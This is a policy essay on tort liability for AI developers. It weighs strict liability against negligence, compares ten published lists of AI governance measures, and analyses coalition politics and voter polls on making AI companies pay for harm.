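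Weil thinks tort law should be the main tool for addressing AI risk. He sees the main problem as a negative externality, in which developers create risks that other people bear. Governments can tax carbon dioxide because economists can estimate the damage from each ton, but the risk from a particular AI model is harder to estimate. When a model injures someone, though, the victim can often trace the injury to that model, so making the developer pay afterwards is more practical than taxing the developer beforehand.

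Weil's other main argument is that strict liability would reward companies for inventing new precautions as well as adopting existing ones, because they would owe less if fewer people got hurt. A regulator can require precautions that already exist, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, and developers understand their models better than a government agency does. Weil thinks negligence law wouldn't reward invention, since a company can show reasonable care by following established practice.

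This seems right about ordinary precautions, but outsiders still need to understand the technology. A jury has to decide which precautions were reasonable under negligence, and would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe under Weil's version of strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues also point out that courts may struggle to find independent experts, because many leading researchers have close ties to the companies.

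They also worry that strict liability could discourage useful AI. A developer keeps only part of its model's benefit to society, so if it must pay for all the harm, it may drop projects that would do more good than harm. Weil would rather subsidise the benefits directly, and notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies. Subsidies would be better targeted than excusing developers from paying for injuries, but only if they reach the projects that liability would discourage.

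The two sides disagree less than the words "subsidiary" and "centrepiece" suggest. Weil would rely more on legislatures than on courts to set the liability rules. He accepts that tort law cannot deal well with election disinformation or foreign developers, and that developers may need government help against state-backed hackers. Van der Merwe and colleagues want lawsuits to continue once regulators are in place, partly because an industry would find it harder to influence many courts than a single agency. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises a panel whose participants also listed courts as one of six tools, alongside sector rules and safe harbours.

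Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, wants tort law to play a much smaller role and contracts to settle most disputes between developers and their customers. He thinks liability already burdens American businesses too much, and that judges and juries should not decide highly technical questions. He also cites research that casts doubt on whether liability makes companies take precautions. He expects lawyers to stretch even a statute limited to catastrophes until it covers ordinary accidents. As one compromise, he has suggested protecting companies that meet best practices set by the industry or a standards body.

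Ball is right that there is little evidence that liability makes firms more careful, but there is also less evidence that it seriously damages innovation than its critics suggest. His preference for contracts makes sense for a bank that can negotiate with OpenAI over who pays for errors, but much less for a 14-year-old who clicked through Character.AI's terms. A bystander has no contract, so if she cannot sue, she bears the loss herself, even when the developer could have prevented it cheaply. A safe harbour would also give companies less reason to do more than the standard requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this could stop safety practices from developing while they are still immature.

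### Ordinary harms and catastrophes

Several objections to relying on tort law are much weaker for ordinary harms. A large developer can usually afford the damages. A family with a chat log can show what the chatbot told their son, even if they struggle to prove that its advice caused his death. Courts are slow, but a company that expects to lose a lawsuit in seven years still has a reason to change its product now. Weil's point about developers' superior knowledge is also persuasive here, because a regulator could not easily write a rule for every kind of conversation. Regulation remains better for small or hidden losses. If biased software rejects thousands of job applicants who never learn why, an agency can investigate even though no single applicant has reason to sue.

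For catastrophes, van der Merwe and colleagues have the stronger case, because developers can pay only so much and courts are slow. The studies of medical devices offer little reassurance, because device injuries are common enough to produce a steady supply of plaintiffs. Weil is right that regulators don't know how to make advanced AI safe, but regulators can at least delay a release or require more testing while researchers try to find out.

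### If the risk of catastrophe is small

For someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, the case for liability rests mainly on compensating people like Sam Nelson's parents. Compensation would help them whether or not it made OpenAI more careful, so that case holds even though the evidence that liability reduces injuries is weak. The harm to innovation also looks tolerable in most of the industries economists have studied. It is much greater when awards are enormous and unpredictable, or when suppliers have to pay for products they did not design.

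This evidence supports keeping negligence and ordinary products liability claims against developers and deployers. It is weaker support for strict liability for every injury, because nobody has shown that the extra liability would prevent enough harm to justify losing the useful products it might discourage.

In principle, even Weil's punitive damages would cost firms little if the catastrophic risk were tiny, because the damages depend on the expected harm. But someone who thinks the risk is small and expects juries to exaggerate it could reasonably support ordinary liability and oppose the punitive damages.

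## Why do lists of no-regret AI measures often leave liability out?

Several prominent lists of measures meant to make sense under many views of AI do not recommend ordinary liability, even though people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree on it. Part of the reason is that "no-regret" can mean at least three things, and liability does not qualify under all of them.

### Three meanings of "no-regret"

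Climate economists define "no-regret" exactly. In *No Regrets Options*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, classifies a way of cutting greenhouse gas emissions as no-regret if its benefits outweigh its costs. By convention, economists don't count avoided climate damage among those benefits.

Suppose insulating a building costs $1,000 and saves $1,200 in heating bills (invented figures). The insulation saves a net $200 even if greenhouse gases are harmless. Cleaner local air would also count as a benefit under the IPCC's definition of no-regret measures, in the version given on GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports. For AI, the equivalent question is whether a measure would be worth its cost to society if no AI catastrophe ever happened. A measure can pass this test and still leave some people worse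 off, such as the heating-oil dealer who sells less oil.

A policy can also be no-regret because it does well in many possible futures. The IPCC also advises governments to consider how robust their policies are "against a range of possible future worlds". Decision theorists define regret more precisely, as the gap between the result of a choice and the best available result. The scores in this table are invented.

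| Policy | Score if AI stays an ordinary technology | Score if advanced AI is very dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary liability | 2 | 5 |
| Ban on large training runs | −30 | 50 |

If advanced AI is very dangerous, a country that chose only liability scores 5 when it could have scored 50, so its regret is 45. Strictly speaking, then, liability is not a no-regret policy, and hardly any other policy would be either. Most people use the term more loosely, for a policy that is better than doing nothing in every future they take seriously. With these scores, liability meets this looser definition and the ban does not.

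A country that adopts liability can still ban large training runs later. The IPCC mentions a broader definition of "no-regret", under which a policy must not lock a country out of even better outcomes, but says that researchers on emission cuts had not adopted it. Some writers on AI policy have since made a similar idea central to their work.

In politics, "no-regret" often means that no important party loses. Economists call a change that helps somebody and hurts nobody a Pareto improvement. This no-loser test is much harder to pass than the IPCC's, because the heating-oil dealer could use it to block the insulation.

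### Does liability qualify?

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a precaution would cost an AI developer $2 million and prevent $5 million of expected injuries to other people. The developer doesn't take the precaution because it doesn't pay for the injuries. A liability law would make the developer take it, but would add $1 million in lawyer and court costs. Society would gain $2 million overall, so the law passes the social-cost test.

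Compensation does not help a law pass this test in the same way. If OpenAI pays $1 million to a bereaved family, the family's gain and OpenAI's loss cancel out in a simple sum. Liability therefore passes only if it prevents enough injuries, and the evidence that it does is weak, or if the sum gives more weight to money paid to victims. The extra weight seems reasonable, since $1 million matters far more to a family than to OpenAI, but it is a judgement about fairness that someone compiling a list of no-regret measures could dispute.

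Weil's punitive damages almost certainly fail the social-cost test, because nearly all their benefit comes from making a catastrophe less likely, and the test leaves that benefit out. Failing the test is not a decisive objection to them. In 1995 the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* described significant no-regret opportunities in most countries, but added that risk aversion and the precautionary principle gave reasons to go beyond no-regret measures. It also acknowledged that doing so would raise the question of who should pay.

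Economists disagree about whether no-regret options exist. If the economy already works efficiently, every cut in emissions must cost something. The IPCC replies that such options depend on failures in markets or institutions, such as poor information or costs that companies impose on others. An AI developer that does not pay for injuries to bystanders is a clear example of such a failure, and making it pay is the standard remedy. The measures that the IPCC suggested in 1995 included climate policy's nearest equivalent of liability, which was ending policies that let polluters avoid environmental costs.

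Liability also does fairly well across different futures. If AI stays an ordinary technology, families like Sam Nelson's can sue. If it becomes dangerous gradually, lawsuits over smaller accidents might make developers more careful before a larger one happens. If a catastrophe comes without warning, liability probably won't have helped much, though it usually won't have done much harm.

Liability can discourage companies from recording what they know, and a government might regret that if it later needed to find out what AI systems could do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies how an opposing attorney could use an engineer's email about a design problem. The paper's solution is to require companies to keep documentation.

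Liability almost inevitably fails the no-loser test, because it makes the industry as a whole pay for precautions and injuries that it could previously ignore. In the example, the developer is at least $2 million worse off. A careful developer might still gain if the law cost its careless rivals more.

### Common ground without liability

In 2025, two groups with very different expectations of AI published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Their median estimates for when AI will be able to do virtually everything top humans can do were 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to bring change gradually, as electricity and the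 internet did. They think humans will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

The two groups nevertheless found many actions that they considered "sensible in any possible future world". They want governments to build enough technical expertise to follow the industry and to make frontier developers disclose their safety measures. They also want independent auditors to test systems during and after training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Both groups agreed that today's AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

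They never mention liability. The safe harbours they ask for would protect independent researchers who test AI systems, not developers facing claims from people their systems injured.

The statement omits liability, but this doesn't show that either group rejects it. Most of the statement is about predictions, and it grew out of a July 2025 workshop where participants were looking for disagreements about the near future. Both groups also accept that AI will be a normal technology until much more powerful AI arrives. Products liability is part of the law that normally applies to technologies, so one might expect both groups to favour applying it to AI, but nothing in the statement shows that they considered it.

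### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI set out a much more explicit rule for choosing measures: the measures should impose "only negligible burdens on AI companies". They argue that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive or what dangers it will bring, and that governments need years to prepare for it. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the government's ability to regulate well later.

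Winter and Bullock's list includes reports to government, public transparency, outside audits, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security at AI laboratories and more technical staff in government. They cite a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed as an example of a light burden, and estimate that it would have required about five companies to email the government once every few months. Audits would cost companies more, but Winter and Bullock think the burden would still be fairly small if governments designed them well.

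*Radical Optionality* aims mainly to protect AI companies, and the innovation they produce, from significant costs. It is much less concerned about the cost to the public. It argues that governments should spend almost without limit on preparing for transformative AI, even on measures with a 95 percent chance of being useless. Taxpayers can lose a great deal under this approach, so the paper does not fully apply the no-loser test.

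Liability would shift costs in the opposite direction, from the public to the companies, and Winter and Bullock do not include it among their main recommendations. But they support it elsewhere in the same essay, where they reply to people who would leave most AI governance to private bodies. There they call the prospect of tort liability one of companies' main incentives not to build systems that could harm large numbers of people. They doubt that current tort law makes companies careful enough and want legislatures to start "sensible reforms as soon as possible", but they do not say which reforms.

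Bullock (2026) went further in a July article for AI Frontiers, describing Weil's combination of strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages as compatible with radical optionality, and tort liability as a valuable tool for increasing it. A punitive award of several billion dollars would not be a negligible burden, so he presumably means that governments could adopt both approaches, not that Weil's proposal meets the low-burden rule.

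### Ten lists compared

The table below compares ten lists published between 2023 and 2026. Each recommends several measures and either was written to find agreement between people with different views, comes from a broad group, or favours measures that place little burden on developers. The number of lists that omit liability doesn't show how common omission is, because the lists are well-known or easily found examples, not a random sample. Two of them, from the Center for AI Safety and from Arnold and Toner, were chosen partly because they include liability.

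Casper and his co-authors divide regulation into rules about what developers may do with AI and rules about how they do it. They propose 15 measures of the second kind, mostly documentation requirements, because these would produce evidence about AI's risks at little cost. One measure would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, much as the final version of SB 1047 would have done. It was the only one of the 15 that none of the seven jurisdictions they checked in February 2025 had adopted or proposed, even in part.

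Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, published *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026*. The steering committee that helped choose the priorities had members from Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft as well as from research and advocacy organisations. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, drew up a list of 11 priorities. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, he looks for measures that are helpful, or at least roughly neutral, "according to many perspectives". Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, a large international group of mostly AI researchers, published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science* in 2024.

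The other two are official. Four senators, two from each party, published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. The final version of the California report on frontier AI, which Governor Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047, came out in June 2025.

| List | Who wrote it | How they chose measures | Treatment of liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Catastrophe group | Existing proposals that address both present and future harms | Recommended, and listed first |
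| Arnold and Toner, 2024 | Two policy researchers | Shared interests of ethics and catastrophe camps | Recommended, and listed last |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | International group of academics | Measures against extreme risks | Recommended for harms that developers could foresee and prevent |
| Senate roadmap, 2024 | Two Democratic and two Republican senators | Areas of bipartisan agreement | Committees should consider whether new standards are necessary |
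| Casper and colleagues, 2025 | Three computer scientists | Light rules that produce evidence | Not one of the 15 measures, though one would help courts judge a developer's care |
| California report, 2025 | Academics and policy experts | Principles for frontier AI policy, based on evidence | Not a main recommendation |
| Asterisk joint statement, 2025 | Forecasters and computer scientists who disagree about AI's future | Actions that make sense in any future | Not mentioned |
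| Partnership on AI, 2026 | Nonprofit, with company and civil society advisers | Priorities for policymakers in 2026 | One line, calling for better understanding of liability and the need for it |
| Winter and Bullock, 2026 | Two researchers at a legal institute | Useful in many futures, at negligible cost to companies | Not on the main list, but the essay urges tort reform |
| Todd, 2026 | Writer on careers and AI risk | Helpful or neutral on many views, and neglected | Not mentioned |

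Three of the ten lists recommend liability, two suggest studying it, and five leave it out of their main recommendations. Among those five, Winter and Bullock still want tort reform, and Casper and his co-authors give courts a role. So the lists tend to give liability less prominence than transparency and audits, rather than ignore it.

The three lists that recommend liability date from 2023 and 2024, and the five that leave it out are from 2025 or later. The veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 and the European Commission's decision to drop its AI Liability Directive may have made liability look less achievable. But the later lists come from different people with different aims, and ten lists are too few to tell whether these setbacks mattered.

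### Did industry keep it off?

Industry opposition is the most obvious explanation, and it fits the Partnership on AI's list quite well. Under its priority on AI agents, most of the recommendations are concrete tasks, such as establishing transparency standards, testing ways to monitor agents and funding better evaluations. The one on liability is only to "deepen understanding". The steering committee included Janet Haven of Data & Society, which has backed the consumer groups' model chatbot bill and its strict liability rule. It also included people from companies that might have to pay damages under such a rule. The committee may have settled on wording that nobody minded, although there is no public record of its discussions.

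*Radical Optionality* sets out to recommend only measures that cost companies very little, which rules out most new liability. Industry's interests can therefore affect the list without any company objecting. Winter and Bullock have a good reason for this rule, since they want measures that governments could pass quickly and that would not slow innovation. They also argue that people who want much stricter regulation should support the same measures in the meantime.

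Industry opposition does not explain why Todd's list leaves out liability. His priorities include preparing for an international slowdown in AI development and an emergency off-switch, which many companies would dislike more than a negligence law. Neither he nor the people behind the joint statement say they left measures out to please companies.

Doubts about how much liability helps against catastrophes better explain Todd's omission. He looks for measures with the greatest potential in the most dangerous scenarios, especially loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power and engineered pandemics. Ordinary damages do little about disasters that no company could pay for. But Bengio and colleagues, who were also writing about extreme risks, recommended liability, partly because it would give developers a reason to invest in safety.

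### Too many designs, or no obvious heading

"Support liability" is also an ambiguous recommendation, because it could refer to several different policies. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sorts the options for harms from AI agents into three designs. The stick is ordinary tort suits. The carrot is a liability shield for companies that accept duties such as outside audits and disclosure. The net is a no-fault scheme that pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame.

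These designs would affect Sam Nelson's parents very differently. With the stick, they could sue OpenAI but would have to prove their case. With the carrot, OpenAI might escape the suit if it had passed its audits. With the net, they could receive money without proving carelessness, though possibly less than a jury would have awarded. A list-writer who recommends "AI liability reform" without specifying the design could end up supporting a law that makes it harder for the parents to sue.

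Most lists include transparency, even though people also disagree about how to design transparency rules. Winter and Bullock, for example, separate what companies should publish from what they should tell only the government. But a weak transparency law usually leaves the public knowing at least as much as before, and legislators can strengthen it later. A badly designed liability law can leave victims worse off than no law at all, as the Illinois shield would have done. Disagreement over design is therefore a better reason to leave out liability than to leave out transparency.

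Another, less political explanation is that liability doesn't fit the format of many lists. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) asked 92 experts what AI laboratories should do, and 51 replied. On average, they agreed with all 50 proposed practices, and five of these, including risk assessments before release and outside audits, got 98 percent support. A survey of what laboratories should do is unlikely to include a law that lets other people sue them.

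One reader of *The AI regulator's toolbox*, a long list of AI governance practices published on the forum LessWrong, praised it as comprehensive but suggested adding third-party liability and compulsory insurance, and was not sure which heading they belonged under. Liability is also hard to classify under the division between what developers may do and how they do it, because it leaves both choices to developers and makes them pay for the harm that results. It also relies on victims, lawyers and courts, while government agencies or laboratories carry out most of the measures on these lists.

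### Existing law, lawyers and party politics

Lists of new measures may also leave liability out because tort law already applies to AI and victims can already use it. Winter and Bullock do treat existing tort liability as a deterrent. But this cannot be their whole reason, because they doubt that current tort law is adequate, and they are willing to list improvements to existing law, such as extending whistleblower protections that California already has.

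A lack of lawyers explains very little of the omission. Winter and Bullock work at a legal institute, and Bullock has a law degree from Yale. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California report, is a former justice of the California Supreme Court. The Center for AI Safety, which is not a legal organisation, put liability first. The panel RAND summarised included courts among its tools, but the meeting was about liability, so courts would probably have come up whoever attended.

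In the United States, party politics could also discourage people from listing liability. Republicans have often tried to limit lawsuits against businesses, and trial lawyers have been important supporters of Democrats. That could help explain why the bipartisan Senate roadmap only asked committees to consider new standards. However, Hawley and Blackburn, both Republicans, have since proposed extensive liability for AI developers, so opinion no longer splits neatly by party. None of the people who omitted liability gives partisanship as a reason, and US partisanship cannot explain much about an international list.

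The low-burden rule is the best-supported explanation for why *Radical Optionality* leaves liability out, because Winter and Bullock state the rule openly. For the other lists, the reasons are mostly guesswork, but liability's awkward fit in a list of tasks for agencies and laboratories seems to matter more than outright opposition to it.

### Liability by another route

Several measures on these lists would also give plaintiffs evidence, so companies may lose more from transparency than the small cost of writing a report. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the worry that documentation could harm industry by leading to new regulation and liability. They reply that new rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded people that they should. That is a fair answer to the charge that documentation makes further rules inevitable, but it means that even light measures may not pass the no-loser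 test for long.

A clause that preserves victims' existing right to sue, like the one in Illinois's SB 315, comes closer to passing all three tests. It would not require companies to pay anything they don't already owe, and it would leave legislatures free to choose a better system later.

Winter and Bullock come close to recommending this when they oppose broad federal preemption of state AI laws. They point out that the final version of the 2025 moratorium on such laws would have exempted "generally applicable laws", but that it was not entirely clear which laws would qualify. Ordinary tort law probably would have, but a clause naming it would have removed the doubt and disadvantaged only companies hoping for an immunity they did not yet have.

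## Whose agreement makes a measure a shared one?

New liability will rarely count as a shared measure if AI companies must agree to it, because they would have to pay for it. If only consumer, ethics and catastrophe groups must agree, it qualifies about as easily as outside audits do.

### Who pays and who benefits

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. AI policy has examples of all four combinations.

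| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Liability for catastrophes: a few developers pay, and everyone is slightly safer |
| Few | Few | Interest-group politics | Liability for chatbot deaths: developers pay, and bereaved families receive the money |
| Many | Few | Client politics | The Illinois shield: developers save money, and anyone might become an uncompensated victim |
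| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Government testing of AI models: taxpayers pay, and everyone is slightly safer |

Wilson thought entrepreneurial measures were hard to pass because the few who pay organise against them, while most of those who would benefit barely notice. Passing one usually takes a scandal or a determined campaigner. The problem is extreme for catastrophe liability, since the people it saves will never know they were in danger. Liability for chatbot deaths is easier to organise around, because families like Megan Garcia's know what they have lost. That may be why child-safety and victims' groups dominate the AI LEAD Act's list of endorsers.

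The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how unlikely allies can support the same rule. In his example, Baptists wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. In AI liability, the bereaved parents resemble the Baptists, and the trial lawyers, who usually earn a share of what their clients win, resemble the bootleggers. The lawyers' interest doesn't weaken the parents' case, but it could influence what kind of liability law the coalition asks for.

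Large developers could be bootleggers too, if liability ruined their smaller competitors. Beecher Local's *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire* (2026) reports that a witness named Kahn accepted core safety rules but warned that strict and broad liability could hurt small technology companies disproportionately. Yandle's theory might lead one to expect large developers to campaign for strict liability, but they have not. OpenAI and Anthropic did support an Illinois law, SB 315, but it puts its main duties only on the largest developers, so it burdens start-ups little.

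### Agreement without shared reasons

When people agree on what to do but not on why, lawyers call it an "incompletely theorized agreement." Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed such agreements as a way for people worried about AI's present harms to work with people worried about its long-term dangers. Their examples included military AI and disinformation, but not liability.

A consumer group may want OpenAI to compensate Sam Nelson's parents, and a catastrophe group may want it to test its next model more carefully. Both can support a liability law that makes developers pay for harm caused by their defective systems, even if they disagree about whether compensation or deterrence matters more.

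Stix and Maas warn that these agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out how far they extend. This one would break as soon as a legislator proposed a no-fault fund that paid families quickly and ended their right to sue. A consumer group might accept the fund, but a catastrophe group would ask whether developers still had a reason to be careful.

They also warn against settling for principles too vague to imply any particular policy. "Developers should be responsible for harm" is nearly that vague, whereas the endorsers of the consumer groups' model chatbot bill supported a specific text.

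### A coalition without the AI companies

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026 and gives liability a prominent place among its 33 principles. It calls for developers and deployers to be legally liable for defects, for misrepresenting what their systems can do and for inadequate safety controls, with deadlines for suing that allow for harms that emerge slowly. It also says that companies should not be able to escape responsibility by blaming the AI, and that executives should face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

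The signatories are unusually varied. The list in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) includes Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader and Megan Garcia, along with organisations such as the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, Public Citizen, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the Alliance for Secure AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list. They would have found signing awkward, both because of liability and because the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* quotes a supporter's warning about power in the hands of "a handful of billionaires and their machines".

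So a broad coalition that leaves out the major developers can ask for liability, but it is less clear what kind of liability it wants. Signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, which do not mention insurance or punitive damages or specify whether liability should be strict or based on negligence. The Project Liberty Institute signed with a note that some of the provisions on liability would need elaboration. Fathom also signed, although its own proposal would give certified companies some legal protection.

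Excluding companies doesn't guarantee that a joint statement will include liability, either. The joint statement in Asterisk had no industry authors and did not mention it. Nor did the short public statement of October 2025, also organised by the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### Four measures under three rules

To show how much the choice of coalition matters, this small example scores four measures by whether each constituency supports them. "Yes" means a prominent part of the constituency has backed the measure, not that every group in it has. National-security groups come later because their positions are hard to find.

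Most of the evidence for consumer groups comes from the declaration. Its principles include honest claims about what systems can do, independent oversight, and being able to find out why a system caused harm, which is related to incident reporting but not the same. Arnold and Toner listed disclosure, audits and liability among the interests that ethics groups share with catastrophe groups.

SB 315 is the best evidence on the other two constituencies. According to a Transformer report quoted by Miller, AI safety organisations, OpenAI and Anthropic all backed the bill, which requires published safety frameworks and outside audits. Developers would also have to report dangerous incidents, Representative Daniel Didech said in Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). But Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, an industry group,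 objected to the audits, saying no American company is accredited to audit frontier models. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* describes how hard the industry fought the liability provisions in SB 1047.

| Measure | Consumer | Ethics | Catastrophe | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules | Yes: Future of Life Institute | Yes: Arnold and Toner | Yes: Miller | Yes: Miller |
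| Incident reporting | Probably: Future of Life Institute | Probably: Future of Life Institute | Yes: Miller and Beecher Local | Yes: Miller and Beecher Local |
| Outside audits | Yes: Future of Life Institute | Yes: Arnold and Toner | Yes: Miller | Divided: Miller and Beecher Local |
| New liability | Yes: Future of Life Institute | Yes: Arnold and Toner | Yes: Center for AI Safety | Mostly no: The Argument |

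If every constituency must agree, transparency and incident reporting pass, while audits and liability fail. If agreement from three of the four constituencies is enough, or from everyone except the regulated industry, all four measures pass. Liability is therefore tied for last under the first rule and tied for first under the other two, even though each constituency's position is the same.

The result also depends on how one divides the constituencies. If "industry" meant only OpenAI and Anthropic, audits would pass even if every constituency had to agree, and only liability would fail. If large developers, start-ups, deployers and insurers each counted separately, liability's three reliable supporters would be one short of a majority of the seven constituencies. Deployers might be the easiest to persuade.

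The measure's wording matters as much. A clause that only preserves existing rights to sue might count as shared under all three rules, since SB 315 became law with such a clause and two of the largest developers had endorsed the bill.

### Lawyers, insurers and deployers

Trial lawyers are the most dependable supporters of liability. Their national association endorsed the AI LEAD Act. A lawyer who takes a third of a hypothetical $9 million award earns $3 million, so lawyers have good reason to support rules that make cases easier to win or awards larger. They have much less reason to support a no-fault fund, even if it would pay families sooner. They might also object to Weil's suggestion that some of the punitive damages should go to someone other than the plaintiff.

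An insurer's interest in making AI developers liable depends on whom it insures. Suppose an AI tool misreads a scan and a hospital's insurer pays the patient $5 million. That insurer can usually take over any claim the hospital has against the developer, so it would want the developer to be liable, while the developer's own insurer would not. New liability also creates demand for new policies, but American insurers have long campaigned to limit lawsuits, partly because they find very large awards hard to predict.

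Deployers would generally prefer that developers pay, especially since OpenAI's standard terms limit what a business customer can recover. Senator Rachel Ventura's Illinois bill, SB 3502, would suit deployers fairly well because, according to the Illinois General Assembly's synopsis, it would make them liable as developers in much the same narrow circumstances as the AI LEAD Act. Ventura told Transformer that fear of lawsuits might encourage developers to do more research before releasing a product (*AI's next big blue battleground*).

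Some developers want the rules to apply to products that use a model, not to the model itself. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, quoted in The Argument, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and thought it made more sense to regulate the blender. For liability, that would mean making the hospital or shop that uses the model pay, instead of the company that trained it. His comparison works better for a developer whose customers rebuild its model than for OpenAI, which designs and runs ChatGPT itself.

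Deployers still have not publicly opposed developers on liability. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents both, opposed SB 1047. Deployers may expect developers to pass on the cost of liability through higher prices, or they may fear that plaintiffs will sue deployers too, as the consumer groups' model bill would allow.

### Developers disagree too

OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on the Illinois shield but later moved closer. In May 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the state's Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the liability shield in SB 3444. She said OpenAI had backed the bill for other reasons, mainly to harmonise safety rules, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the shield for an endorsement (Miller).

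This explanation weakens the evidence that OpenAI wanted immunity for catastrophes, but it is odd, because the shield was the bill's main provision. The official synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) begins with it. Still, OpenAI's change of position suggests that public criticism can make a company give up a liability demand, at least when the demand was unlikely to succeed anyway.

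### National-security groups and the contractor defence

No leading national-security organisation seems to have taken a clear public position on whether AI developers should pay private victims. The closest statements come from individuals. Arnold and Toner called liability common ground while working at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, signed the Pro-Human declaration.

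People concerned with national security could support or oppose liability. A developer liable for attacks carried out with a stolen copy of its model would probably guard the model better, which should appeal to anyone worried about foreign spies. But someone who mainly wants the United States to stay ahead of China may fear that lawsuits would slow American companies down.

Military suppliers already have some protection from liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine who drowned in a helicopter crash argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outward against the water. The Supreme Court held that state law cannot make a military supplier liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government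 did not.

This government contractor defence would help a company that built a targeting system to the Pentagon's detailed design. It would probably not help a company that sold the Pentagon an ordinary chatbot, because the government would not have specified how the model worked. It would not protect OpenAI in a suit over a teenager's use of ChatGPT. National-security groups could therefore support liability for consumer products and still defend military suppliers' protection.

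Congress has gone further for counterterrorism technology. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, sellers of approved products owe no punitive damages in claims arising from an act of terrorism, and their liability cannot exceed the insurance the government requires them to carry. Security groups might ask for similar protection for AI used in defence. Catastrophe groups would then have to decide whether to accept an exception for some of the most dangerous systems.

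If national-security groups had a vote in the scoring example and opposed new liability, the measure would still have the support of three of the five constituencies, but it would fail the rule that everyone except industry must agree.

### What voters think

Every recent poll on the subject has found that most Americans want AI companies to be responsible for harm. But the polls' questions differ considerably, and most of the sponsors have an interest in the answer.

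The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) gives the full wording of one poll question, which asked respondents to choose between two statements. The first was that people and companies that build AI "must be responsible for harms it causes", with clear safety standards, real oversight and honest reporting of failures. The second was that accountability should focus on "real negligence and fraud", with safe harbours for good-faith builders and light oversight. Neither statement suited someone who wanted negligence liability with strict oversight, so the 72 percent who chose the first did not necessarily want strict liability.

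The poll that opponents cited against SB 3444 is harder to judge. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supports stricter AI laws, said that 90 percent of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability (Miller). According to Transformer, the firm Impact Research carried out the poll for his group and Encode AI. Transformer's description could mean that the figure covers only Democrats and independents, and the exact question does not appear to be public. SB 3444 would also have kept reckless developers liable, so it was not a complete exemption.

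DOAR (2026), a consultancy for trial lawyers, asked people eligible for jury duty about suicides that followed chatbot conversations. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), from a think tank that often polls on AI regulation, offered a choice between guardrails and no regulation. The table also includes a poll by the magazine The Argument, which gave no sample size.

| Sponsor | Sample | Question | Result |
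|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | American voters | Should companies be liable if following a chatbot's advice leads to harm? | 79 percent said definitely or probably |
| Secure AI Project and Encode AI | Illinois voters, perhaps excluding Republicans | Should AI companies be exempt from liability? | About 90 percent opposed |
| Future of Life Institute | 1,004 likely voters | Broad responsibility and oversight, or a focus on negligence and fraud? | 72 to 15 percent |
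| Future of Life Institute | The same voters | Should developers and deployers be liable for defects, misrepresentation and inadequate safety controls? | 73 percent agreed |
| DOAR | 1,010 adults eligible for jury service | Are companies responsible when their chatbot plays a role in a suicide? | Two-thirds said yes |
| AIPI | 1,007 likely voters | No regulation, with users responsible for illegal activity, or required guardrails? | 8 to 78 percent |

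AIPI's question is the weakest evidence on liability, since people may have rejected the first option only because it meant no regulation at all. The Argument's question is the most direct, but "liable" could mean liable for carelessness or liable in every case.

DOAR also found that people who knew more about AI or used it more were less likely to blame companies, and that younger people blamed companies less than older people did. Support for liability could therefore fall as more people use chatbots, although more publicity about deaths could raise it.

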